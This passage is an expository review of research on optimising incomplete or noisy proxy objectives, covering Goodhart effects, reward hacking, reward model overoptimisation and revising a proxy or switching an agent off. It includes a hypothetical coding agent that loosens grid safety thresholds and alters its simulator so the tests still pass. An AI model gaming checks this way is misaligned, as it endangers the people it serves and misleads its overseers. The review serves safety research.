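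In a region with almost no doctors, patients already go without care for as long as they can bear, so reassurance from the medical chatbot can hardly make them wait longer. The unlisted attribute is at or near its floor, and better answers may be a clear gain even if the developer ignores everything else. In a region with good clinics, the same product could leave people worse off. The actual loss from a single scorecard can therefore be positive in one region and negative in another.

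An earlier round of optimisation can also produce a poor starting state. A platform that has spent years maximising clicks may have little diversity left to lose. Actual Balance then fails, and optimising the next proxy may well improve on the start, but only because the start was so bad. Suppose the content recommender starts with all four attributes at 3, for a total of 12, instead of with high diversity and well-being. Optimising the same proxy then raises the total to 14.14, but the ideal loss is still 5.86.

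### When measuring the true objective is worth its cost

With both floors at 0, the department's ideal loss is about 2.40 from either start, while its actual loss is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2). The ideal loss is never smaller than the actual loss, and the gap between them is the improvement that was available at the start. Neth uses the ideal loss to decide whether better measurement is worthwhile. Finding and maximising the true objective is at least as good as maximising the proxy if the utility given up to do so, c, is no more than the ideal loss.

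This rule compares only two options. At a cost of 1, measuring the true objective gives the department 5.64. From (2, 2), that beats both maximising the proxy and doing nothing. From (3, 3), it beats maximising the proxy, but doing nothing is better, at 6. If the department could raise x with its spare resources and stop before cutting significance, it would reach 6.58 from (3, 3) and 6 from (2, 2), both better than measuring.

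The rule is also hard to apply, because calculating the ideal loss requires knowing the true objective. A principal has to estimate the loss before making the measurement that would reveal it. Neth adds that if several states maximise the proxy, one can calculate the loss for the worst of them.

### A bounded objective compared with the status quo

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, write that it is unclear whether the scenarios in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's 2020 paper are easy to avoid. They set out conditions for catastrophe without using attributes or floors, and with the true reward of every outcome between −1 and 1.

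One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. A capable agent loosens the thresholds to reduce outages and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, which creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

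Marklund and colleagues use two baselines. The *contemporary value* is the best expected reward from behaviour chosen without information about the environment or the designer's wishes. They treat it as the value of the world before anyone deploys the AI. The *primordial value* is the best expected reward from a capable agent that optimises an objective chosen without that information. They expect it to be far lower, because an untrained robot just falls over, whereas a superintelligent robot with a random goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal. A catastrophe is an expected reward below a safety threshold set between these two values.

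Under their main theorem, a proxy must contain at least D/p bits of information about the true reward to avoid catastrophe. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above the results of optimising an uninformed objective, and p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome. When p is low, the proxy needs more information because it has to rank many alternatives correctly in case the best outcomes are impossible.

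How demanding this is depends on the inputs. With a threshold of 0.5, uninformed results of 0.01 and p of one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes. That would rule out very few modern training methods. Marklund and colleagues reach millions or billions of terabytes for the coding agent because they suppose that specifying even one safe outcome might take terabytes, which makes safe outcomes extraordinarily rare. The theorem also treats the rewards of different outcomes as statistically independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about a similar blackout. A second version lets outcomes in the same group share a reward, but the groups remain independent.

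If the assumptions hold, though, catastrophe can occur even when disutility is limited and the floor is not very low. The cause is that the proxy contains too little information, which could be true even if it mentions everything the designer cares about.

### Results about the long run

Neth's conclusions from his two conditions, like Theorems 1 and 2, concern only the long run. Suppose the department starts at (3, 3), uses its spare resources and then gradually gives up significance for more papers. Its utility falls below the starting level once significance (y) drops below 2. That takes ten weeks if significance declines by 0.1 a week, and ten years if it declines by 0.1 a year. The theorems hold in both cases. Neth cites Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead, but thinks it foolish to hope that the harm will come only after we are dead.

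The conditions also don't guarantee that utility improves at first. A department that starts at its best state, with x and y both at about 3.32, begins to lose utility as soon as it trades significance for papers. In the model, the agent causes every change in the world. In practice, a natural disaster or a hostile party might lower utility while optimising the proxy is still helping, or unrelated changes might keep an unlisted attribute from reaching its floor.

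Marklund and colleagues prove a result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, about optimisation that stops short of the long run. Their agent maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from the best uninformed behaviour, and a larger weight on the penalty makes it a weaker optimiser. Some proxy and some strength of optimisation together give an expected reward above the contemporary value, however little information the designer can supply. The result requires only a positive probability that some of the best uninformed behaviours turn out better than others. It does not show how a designer could recognise a suitable strength.

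## How large are the losses in other formal models and in experiments?

To stop optimising a proxy at the right point, a designer needs to know how far it might be from the true objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe this gap by the attributes the proxy omits. Other researchers describe it as an angle between two rewards, a confusion of means with ends, or a random error. The size of the loss depends heavily on which description fits.

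### Can a proxy be safe to maximise without stopping?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy *unhackable* if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. The paper studies reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a rule for choosing actions, called a *policy*, that earns a high numerical reward.

Suppose the medical chatbot can respond to an emergency by referring the patient to an ambulance service, by sending a leaflet, or not at all, and that these are worth 3, 2 and 0 to the patient. The proxy gives one point for any response. If the chatbot has to treat every case the same way, this proxy is unhackable, because the only way to raise it is to go from silence to a response, and either response is better than silence. If the chatbot can treat cases differently, the proxy is hackable, because switching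 from referring 90% of patients and ignoring the rest to sending everyone a leaflet raises the average proxy score from 0.9 to 1 but lowers the average true reward from 2.7 to 2.

Skalse and colleagues show that this problem is almost universal when policies can mix actions in any proportion. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If the proxy and the true reward give those frequencies different weights, some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. The only exceptions are trivial cases where one of the rewards is constant or both rank all policies identically. Leaving terms out of the reward usually doesn't help. But if the system can choose only from a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

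This result covers omissions but does not measure the loss. It shows that a harmful change exists, but the change may be tiny, and an optimiser may never make it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes Laidlaw and colleagues' definition as less strict. That definition compares the outcome with the base policy.

### Stopping early, with a bound

If almost no proxy is safe to maximise, the designer needs a rule for when to stop optimising. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives one from geometry. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction.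 The proxy and the true reward are therefore two directions with some angle θ between them.

An optimiser that starts inside the solid first moves straight along the proxy arrow. If θ is less than 90°, the true reward rises too. When the optimiser reaches a face, it has to move along that face, at some angle φ to the proxy arrow. In the worst case, the true arrow is on the opposite side of the proxy arrow from the direction of travel, so the angle between the true arrow and the direction of travel is φ + θ. The true reward can't fall while that sum is at most 90°.

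Under the resulting stopping rule, the designer stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below a fraction, sin θ, of what it would be if the optimiser moved straight along the arrow. This fraction is one half if the angle is at most 30°, and about 17% if it is at most 10°, which lets the designer continue for longer.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small simulated problems, such as grids that an agent must cross. They made proxies by blending the true reward with a second random reward, which gave 30,400 data points. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure counts falls from the peak, so it does not measure how often the agent ended up worse off than at the start. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any true reward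 within the angle might start to fall, even though most of the others would still be rising.

They also bound the ideal loss. If both rewards have length 1, the shortfall from the best achievable true reward is at most

diameter − distance × cos θ,

where the diameter is the greatest distance between any two policies and the distance is how far the optimiser has moved. With a diameter of 10, a distance of 6 and an angle of 30°, the loss is at most about 4.8. The formula is easiest to justify while the optimiser is moving straight along the proxy, because each unit of distance then adds cos θ to the true reward. An optimiser that has turned along a face may gain less.

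The rule fails if the designer underestimates θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the amount of training data, or from expert judgements of the true reward. Neither method helps with an omission that the experts share.

### Treating a means as an end

A proxy can also cause severe loss when it covers everything and is only slightly wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states, which can be read as a researcher's working life. Ordinary work has a reward of 0. At each step there is a small chance of moving on to a grant application, which has a reward of −1 because writing it is a chore. The researcher can then either keep writing applications forever or submit one and spend one step on a funded project, which has a large reward, before returning to ordinary work.

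Suppose the chance of moving on to an application is 1 in 100 and the project is worth 20. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 a step. Now suppose the proxy matches the true reward except that it gives the application a reward of 1, because applications lead to projects. On the proxy, the full cycle earns about 0.21 a step, but writing applications forever earns 1 a step, so an agent that maximises the proxy never submits anything. Its true reward is −1 a step, the worst possible result.

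Marklund and colleagues measure this fault by a *degree of conflation*, β. The proxy is (1 − β) times the true reward plus β times the *value* of each state, which is the future reward a person expects to follow from it. In the example, a β of about 6% is enough to produce the worst result. They prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, produces that result if the final reward is large enough and the chance of moving on is small enough.

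Collecting more data may not help. Many systems learn a reward from people's choices, assuming that people choose whatever is immediately rewarding. But people also choose things for what they lead to, as when someone who dislikes vegetables eats them for their health. In the model, if people choose between single steps this way, even unlimited data produces a proxy equal to the value, apart from a constant.

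The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever people can rarely reach what they want but an agent can easily stay at an unpleasant step towards it. If the funded project were available every few steps, a slight conflation would do no harm.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, a later paper by Marklund and colleagues, uses a toy case to show how much can be lost when a proxy has too little information. Each outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. Suppose 90% of ordinary policies lead to safe outcomes but only 1% of all outcomes are safe. An agent that maximises a proxy with no information about safety in effect picks an achievable outcome at random, so expected reward drops from 0.9 to 0.01.

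### Why the tail of a random error matters

Statistical models leave out states and actions and treat the proxy as true quality plus an error. Optimising in these models means keeping only the cases with very high scores. The result depends on whether a very high score usually indicates high quality or a large error.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) finds that this depends on the *tail* of the error, which is how quickly the probability of an error shrinks as the error gets larger. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if this probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so extreme values are rare but not negligible. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*, like the normal distribution.

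Suppose the true quality of a chatbot's answers is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table compares two errors, both independent of quality. One has the same distribution as quality. The other is heavy-tailed and exceeds any x above 1 with probability 1/x².

| Lowest score kept | Average true quality with normal error | Average true quality with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
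| 3 | 1.75 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 5.10 | 0.21 |
| 30 | 15.0 | 0.07 |

With the normal error, an answer is much more likely to reach 10 through a quality of 5 and an error of 5 than through an error of 10 alone, because normal probabilities shrink faster and faster as values get larger. Quality therefore accounts for half of the score, and stricter selection keeps improving the answers. With the heavy-tailed error, about one answer in a hundred has an error of at least 10, but fewer than one in three million has a quality of at least 5. Nearly all the answers that score 10 therefore have ordinary quality and a huge error. Selecting for a score of 3 raises average quality somewhat, but as the threshold rises, average quality falls back towards 0, its value without selection.

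Kwa and colleagues call this return to the starting point "catastrophic Goodhart". The ideal loss is large because better answers exist, but the actual loss approaches zero. A principal who uses a lot of optimisation gains nothing from it but is not made worse off.

Developers often try to control such errors by limiting how far training can move a model from its original behaviour. They measure this distance by *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities that the original and trained models give to each answer. With a heavy-tailed error, this limit can fail completely. In the example above, one answer in a trillion has an error of more than a million. A model trained to give such an answer once in 100,000 replies would raise its average score by about 20, with a KL divergence of only about 0.00015, and its true quality would hardly change. Kwa and colleagues prove that policies like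 this exist for every heavy-tailed reward, although training may not find them.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly appeared light-tailed, and a search for unusual high-scoring text found only small gains. But the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous, and the search could not cover every possible text.

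### When the error depends on the goal

Light tails guarantee improvement only if the error is independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which only answers within 1 of average quality have any error, and this error is normally distributed with mean zero. Almost all very high scores then come from these middling answers. As the score threshold rises, the average quality of answers above it tends to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the better of the middling answers need less error to reach the threshold. This average is still far below the scores.

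*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) allows for such dependence and classifies the outcomes. In a *benign* case, the metric and the goal become uncorrelated among the selected cases, but the goal still rises to its maximum. In a *weak* case, the goal stays below a limit that is lower than its maximum. In a *strong* case, the goal falls to its minimum.

In their example of a strong effect, the goal averages 1 and can't go below 0, and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be larger when the goal is lower. For one choice of parameters, the average goal among cases whose metric exceeds m is about 1/m², or about 0.001 at a threshold of 30. A somewhat lighter tail lowers the average further, to about 1/m³ for the next lighter tail in the same family, because a large error is then an even stronger sign of a low goal.

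When the goal and the error are both normal, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that the average goal among cases above a high threshold m is about

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance, which is negative if the error tends to be high when the goal is low. They assume that the goal varies more than the error, which makes the fraction positive, so selection always helps. Without that assumption the fraction can be negative. If a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, it equals −0.25, and stricter selection makes the goal steadily worse even though both tails are light.

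An omitted attribute can produce this situation. The department wants x + y and measures only x, so its error is −y. Suppose a funder selects among many departments by their number of papers, and each extra unit of x goes with 1.5 units less of y on average. Then each unit gained on the metric lowers utility by half a unit on average. The loss depends on how much of the omitted attribute people give up to improve the metric, not on the tail of the error. The same trade-off decides the outcome in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

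### Overoptimising a reward model

Experiments with language models show a similar rise and fall. Developers train chatbots partly by having people compare pairs of answers. A *reward model* learns to predict people's choices, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for what people prefer.

Measuring the damage with people would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true objective. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, on which they trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy and tracked the gold score. They did this with *best-of-n*, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the one the proxy scores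 highest is chosen, and with reinforcement learning, which changes the chatbot itself.

In both cases the gold score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original chatbot, the fitted curves are

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The number α reflects the early gain, β reflects how quickly overoptimisation sets in, and both depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

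Under these formulas, optimisation must go well past the peak before it causes a net loss. If the curves hold that far, best-of-n returns to its starting score at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers per question and returns to zero with about 200 billion. Someone using best-of-n would therefore waste a lot of effort long before becoming worse off than at the start.

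Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely did better than chance. Penalising KL divergence worked much like stopping early, in that it did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the original chatbot.

Independent normal noise can't explain these curves, because a fixed share of every gain in the proxy would then be real and the gold score would never fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that some other kind of error must be present. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and true quality depend on each other, because answers that exploit the reward model's errors may also have features people dislike.

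The pattern also appears in methods that train a chatbot directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the reinforcement learning curve also fits the results of these methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold score.

### How much more data helps

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with newer models to find out how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each.

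They first prove an upper limit in a simplified model, in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The average gain over the original chatbot is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1% and K is large, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most about 2.3 standard deviations, and 300,000 allow about 4.2. Five hundred times as much data less than doubles the limit.

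The formula also suggests stopping once K exceeds the logarithm of the amount of relevant data, because increasing K further can't raise the limit and may lead to overoptimisation. Ten times as much data therefore justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

In the experiments, the highest gold score for each proxy closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the square root explained 99.2% of the variation, but log M itself explained 99.0%, and the tests couldn't distinguish the two fits. The square root fitted better for the larger proxies. The trend also held when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

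These results measure the best achievable gain rather than the damage from going too far, because Aouad and colleagues used the gold scores to find each peak. A developer who can't see the true objective would not know where to stop. Their theoretical model also makes more favourable assumptions than the one in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In their model, an answer about which the data provide no information is, on average, as good as one from the original chatbot, so choosing it by mistake causes no loss on average.

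The gold model also labels every comparison using the whole true objective, so more comparisons provide more information about that objective. If the people or models supplying the labels ignore an attribute, extra labels only make the proxy match an incomplete objective more accurately.

### Omission and noise compared

Of these results, only the theorem by Skalse and colleagues explicitly covers omitted terms. The formula for dependent normal errors and the angle between two rewards can both represent an omission. The independent errors in *Catastrophic Goodhart* are noise. The reward-model experiments mostly concern proxies that are too small or trained on too little data. The table includes Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model for comparison.

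| Model or experiment | Fault in the proxy | Size of the loss | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | Omitted attributes | Unlimited if floors can be low enough | Actual floors, or stopping in time |
| Skalse and colleagues | Any difference in how the rewards rank policies, including omission | Not measured | A finite list of policies |
| Karwowski and colleagues | Reward points in the wrong direction | A fall from the peak in 19.3% of experiments | Early stopping, which gave up 10–44% of reward on average |
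| Marklund and colleagues, 2025 | Means treated as ends | Worst possible average reward | Frequent access to the real goal |
| Marklund and colleagues, 2026 | Too little information | From 0.9 to 0.01 in the toy case above | More information, or a less capable agent |
| Kwa and colleagues, light tails | Independent noise | No actual loss; quality keeps rising | Light tails and independence |
| Kwa and colleagues, heavy tails | Independent noise | The whole gain disappears | A bounded or light-tailed reward |
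| Majka and El-Mhamdi, heavy tails | Error tends to be larger when the goal is lower | Goal falls to its minimum | The goal's lowest possible value |
| Gao and colleagues | Reward model learned from limited data | Gold score rises, then falls | Larger proxies, more data, early stopping |
| Aouad and colleagues | Reward model learned from limited data | Best gain grows only with √log M | More data, with a matching limit on KL divergence |

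## Under what conditions does changing the proxy over time prevent the loss?

In Theorem 2, the principal chooses a proxy once and leaves the agent to optimise it forever. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two changes to this arrangement. The first bars the agent from changing the unlisted attributes. The second has the principal return at regular intervals to replace the proxy or switch the agent off. They keep the compactness assumption that makes a fixed proxy harmful, and add three more. Utility U is concave, so each extra unit of an attribute adds no more utility than the one before. The constraint function C is convex, so each extra unit raises C by at least as much as the one before. Both functions are also twice continuously differentiable, so their sensitivities to the attributes change gradually.

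### Holding the unlisted attributes constant

If the department starts with papers (x) and significance (y) both at 3 and has to keep significance there, it can increase papers only by using spare resources. Utility rises from 6 to 6.585, close to the feasible maximum of 6.644, and does not then fall.

Proposition 2 generalises this case. The principal gives the agent a proxy equal to true utility with every unlisted attribute fixed at its starting value. If those attributes stay at their starting values, the proxy and true utility are equal, so raising the proxy also raises true utility, however hard the agent optimises.

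Holding the unlisted attributes constant makes up for their omission from the proxy, but the proxy must still weigh the listed attributes correctly. Suppose the content recommender begins from its earlier start, with a total of 18, and diversity and well-being are held at 6 each. Maximising revenue plus engagement quality raises each of those two from 3 to about 3.74 and the total to 19.48. If the proxy instead gave revenue nearly all the weight, the agent would give up engagement quality to raise revenue to about 5.29, and the total would fall to 17.29.

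The remedy can also achieve very little. At (1, 4.17), the department publishes few papers of high significance and has no spare resources, so it can't raise x without lowering y, and utility stays at 5.17. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider the restriction hard to impose because it covers a large and unknown set of attributes. Researchers working on limiting an agent's impact try to avoid this problem by restricting changes to the world as a whole, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that to remain difficult to do robustly.

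### When switching off at once is the safest choice

In the second arrangement, the principal and agent play a game in rounds of length δ, the revision interval. At the start of each round, the principal sees the whole history of the world and sends the agent either a proxy or the signal OFF. OFF freezes the world in its current state, without undoing anything the agent has done. If the agent receives a proxy, it spends the round moving the world along some path that would eventually maximise that proxy. If the principal sends the same proxy every round, the game is equivalent to the original model.

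Because the principal can always stop, a loss is no longer inevitable. But Proposition 3 shows that the only choice with no risk is to send OFF in the first round, which guarantees a gain of zero. Otherwise, the agent might raise a listed attribute slightly while cutting an unlisted one enormously. For instance, the department could publish one more paper and let all its others become far less significant, which would count as progress on the proxy. Nothing in the model limits how quickly this can happen, so no revision interval is short enough to prevent it.

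Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result "unsatisfying and unsurprising". The agent destroys resources for no reason, since it cuts significance much further than it needs to free the time for one extra paper. Revising the proxy becomes useful once such behaviour is ruled out.

### An agent that wastes nothing

An agent is *efficient* if it never changes the world more than its proxy requires. More exactly, a state is efficiently reachable if no other feasible state has at least as high a proxy value, keeps every attribute at least as close to its starting value, and keeps some attribute closer. An efficient agent may still cut an unlisted attribute, but only when increasing a listed one requires it. In the department, efficiency leaves only one possible route. The staff first use any spare resources and then give up only as much significance as each further paper requires.

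The principal can now compare sensitivities (the utility gained per unit of resource) and choose the listed attributes so that these trades raise utility. At (1, 4.17), papers (x) use 2 units of the budget of 20 and significance (y) uses 18. The sensitivity is about 0.72 for x and 0.08 for y. If the department moves one unit of budget from significance to papers, x rises by about 0.58 and y falls by about 0.08, so utility rises by about half a unit. The principal should therefore list x.

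Theorem 3 states the general rule. If the principal includes in the proxy the attributes with the highest sensitivities in the current state, and weighs them as true utility does, then within some region around that state, every efficiently reachable state with a higher proxy value also has higher true utility.

The proof relies on the fact that, near the current state, every listed attribute is more sensitive than every unlisted one by at least a fixed margin. Each unit of resource that the agent transfers to the listed attributes therefore adds more utility than it removes, and the total gain grows in proportion to the distance moved. The sensitivities change gradually along the way, which introduces an error that grows with the square of the distance. The gain is therefore larger than the error for small enough moves. How small they must be depends on the margin and on how fast the sensitivities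 change.

The listed attributes must be strictly more sensitive than the rest, because if a listed and an unlisted attribute tied, the agent might take resources from something just as valuable. The principal can avoid most ties by listing fewer attributes. If the proxy has room for J attributes, a suitable choice exists unless the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are all equally sensitive.

### How long the principal can wait

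In Proposition 4, the safe region limits how long the interval between revisions, δ, can be. If the agent moves at a speed below ε, it travels less than ε × δ before the next revision. The principal benefits if every state within that distance lies in the safe region. An agent that moves twice as fast therefore needs revision twice as often. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe this as requiring that the robot not change the world too quickly relative to the time people take to react.

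The department example shows how large the safe region can be. Suppose all resources are in use, so that 2ˣ + 2ʸ = 20, and the efficient agent maximises x from (1, 4.17). Utility rises from 5.17 to its maximum of 6.644 at x = 3.32, which is the best point to switch proxies or stop. Beyond it, a unit of budget adds more utility when spent on significance than on papers. Because the problem is symmetric in x and y, utility falls back to 5.17 at (4.17, 1). If the agent raises x past 4.17, the department is worse off than at the start.

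So x can safely rise by any amount less than 3.17, the difference between the two starting values. The same rule applies from any state on the budget line where y is larger than x. The last column of the table is for an agent that raises x by 0.5 a year.

| State at the last revision | Utility | Sensitivity of x divided by that of y | Safe rise in x | Longest safe interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
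| (1, 4.17) | 5.17 | 9 | 3.17 | 6.3 years |
| (3, 3.585) | 6.585 | 1.5 | 0.585 | 14 months |
| (3.30, 3.34) | 6.644 | 1.03 | 0.04 | 1 month |

The safe interval shrinks towards zero as the department approaches its best state. A principal who revises the proxy on a fixed schedule will therefore eventually wait too long, unless optimisation stops.

Suppose the department starts at (3, 3.585) and revises every year. In the first year it lists papers and moves to about (3.5, 3.12), where utility is 6.62, slightly higher than at the start. The principal now sees that significance is more sensitive and lists that instead. But significance can safely rise by only 0.38, and the agent raises it by 0.5 in a year. The department ends the second year at about (2.95, 3.62), where utility is 6.57, below the initial 6.585. Utility fell below its starting level even though the principal measured every sensitivity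 correctly and chose the right attribute both times.

Overshooting can do only limited damage because the principal always lists the attribute that is currently too low. That attribute is at most 3.32 at a revision and at most 3.82 by the next one, so utility can't end the year below about 6.37. Even that is a large improvement for a department that began at (1, 4.17). Annual revision therefore keeps the improvement guarantee for the department with the poor start, even though utility falls in some years, but breaks it for the department with the good start. The first department would keep the guarantee as long as the agent moved less than about 0.85 between revisions, and the second only if it moved less than about 0.26. A department that starts at its best state can only lose utility, so it should send OFF.

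A principal could avoid the problem by revising more often as the sensitivities converge, by slowing the agent down, or by stopping once the remaining gain is too small to justify the risk. The mistake in the second year can also be reversed, because the department can move back along the budget line. A contributor to the Alignment Newsletter found it interesting that how often the proxy is revised matters even when mistakes are reversible.

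### Reaching the best state

Revision with an efficient agent can also stop too early. Suppose the content recommender's proxy has room for two attributes, and revenue, engagement quality and diversity are all at 4 while well-being is at about 7.21. All resources are in use, and the total is 19.21. The three lower attributes are equally sensitive, so whichever two the principal lists, the agent might take resources from the third. Under Theorem 3, no proxy is guaranteed to be safe here, even though the best possible total is 20.

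Proposition 5 overcomes this by combining revision with the rule that unlisted attributes stay constant. In each round, the principal lists the most and least sensitive attributes, and the agent moves resources from the least sensitive to the most sensitive. The table shows this procedure starting from the recommender's earlier starting state, with the agent finishing each round.

| Round | Listed attributes | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
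|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 1 | Revenue and diversity | 5.24 | 3 | 5.24 | 6 | 19.49 |
| 2 | Engagement quality and well-being | 5.24 | 4.74 | 5.24 | 4.74 | 19.97 |
| 3 | Revenue and engagement quality | 5 | 5 | 5.24 | 4.74 | 19.99 |
| 4 | Diversity and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Optimising four incomplete proxies in succession reaches the best possible state, whereas optimising only revenue and engagement quality ends at 14.14. The revision interval no longer has to be short. With the other attributes held constant, every increase in the proxy is an increase in true utility, so a longer interval only delays the next trade.

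In general, utility keeps rising and has an upper limit, so it approaches some final value. At that value all sensitivities must be equal and no resources can be left over, since otherwise another round would raise utility further. Because U is concave and C is convex, such a state is the best one. This argument does not cover attributes whose best value is their floor. They can be less sensitive than the others even in the best state, so the principal would have to skip them. The procedure also needs at least three attributes, because with only two, a proxy that lists the most and least sensitive would be complete.

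### A checklist for the guarantee

Theorem 3 and Proposition 4 describe a remedy that relies on revising the proxy without holding anything constant. Of the remedies, it is the closest to what a regulator does in practice, and it depends on six conditions.

1. **The principal knows the current sensitivities.** A ranking is enough to choose the attributes, but setting the interval also requires knowing how fast the sensitivities change. At (1, 4.17) a crude estimate will do, because papers are nine times as sensitive as significance. At (3.30, 3.34) the difference is 3%, and a small error would lead the principal to list the wrong one.
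2. **Every attribute can enter the proxy at some time.** Once the department has enough papers, the principal has to list significance. If significance can never go into a proxy, the only other safe choice is to stop.
3. **Speed times interval is smaller than the safe distance.** The safe distance depends on the current state, so an interval that was short enough last year may be too long now.
4. **The agent wastes nothing.** The example tolerates some waste, but less and less as it approaches the best state. For a small move from (1, 4.17), the department still gains if it wastes up to eight ninths of the budget it takes from significance. From (3, 3.585) it can waste at most a third, and from (3.30, 3.34) about 3%.
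5. **The agent accepts each new proxy, and OFF.** In the model it always does, and it never prepares for the next proxy while optimising the current one. A developer who can predict the next revision may behave differently.
6. **Utility and the constraint have the right shape.** Both must be smooth, with U concave and C convex.

Equal sensitivities indicate a good state only if the constraint curves the right way. Suppose utility is still x + y but the constraint is √x + √y ≤ 4, so that each extra unit of an attribute takes fewer resources than the last. This might describe a department that does better by specialising. At (4, 4) the sensitivities are equal and the resources are used up, so a principal who treated equal sensitivities as the signal to stop would stop there. Utility would be only 8, the lowest possible with all resources used, whereas putting everything into x would give 16.

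Smoothness rules out sudden changes, but a patient can often put off seeing a doctor for a week without harm and then deteriorate quickly. If the chatbot's users are just short of the point where they would deteriorate, today's sensitivities are little help in predicting the effect of a slightly longer delay.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume compactness throughout, but their proof of Theorem 3 does not use it. Proposition 5 requires compactness to ensure that there is a best state to approach.

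### Whoever can measure all this hardly needs a proxy

Neth accepts that changing the proxy can sometimes prevent harm. He defends people who "move the goalposts" when an AI system passes a test of intelligence, since they may only be updating a proxy that has turned out to be poor. But he objects to how much the principal must know. The proxy has to list different attributes in different states, so the principal must be able to measure all of them. It must also measure true utility to calculate sensitivities. Proposition 5 also requires the agent to hold constant some attributes that nobody may be able to observe. People use proxies because such measurements are difficult or impossible, so it is unclear why a principal that can make them should use a proxy at all.

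The model supports his reading. It limits how many attributes the proxy can include, but the principal sees the complete state of the world at every revision. This combination is odd if the proxy omits an attribute because nobody can observe it.

It makes more sense if the difficulty is that measuring every attribute routinely would take too much time or money. A head of department might read twenty papers closely every few years and learn that significance has become the more urgent problem, without being able to score every paper for significance. A health regulator could commission an occasional study of whether chatbot users put off seeing a doctor, but such a study would be too slow to run on every new version of every chatbot. Both would then know roughly which attributes matter most at the moment, which is the information Theorem 3 requires.

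But they would still have to add the neglected attribute to the next proxy, which requires a measure that the agent can use every day. The head of department might count citations by other research groups, but that brings back the problem of correlated proxies. So Neth's objection is decisive for attributes that nobody can ever measure, and weaker for those that are only hard to measure. Its strength in practice depends on which kind a proxy usually omits.

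Marklund and colleagues are more hopeful about revision. In their paper on catastrophe, the problem is that a fixed proxy contains too little information, and their theorem applies only if the designer specifies the reward before the agent learns about its environment. They suggest three ways later updates would help: the designer can respond to what the agent does, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and the agent can learn from the environment what the designer wants.

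Their own bound suggests that giving advice later might save a lot of information, because the designer then only has to judge the outcomes the agent could actually bring about and needs no long ranking of alternatives. On the other hand, Marklund and colleagues point out that designers can usually patch any particular failure once they have identified it, but that the number of possible failures is the problem. Waiting to see each one is a poor strategy if the first could be catastrophic. They leave open when continual updating can avert catastrophe.

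### Experiments that renew the proxy

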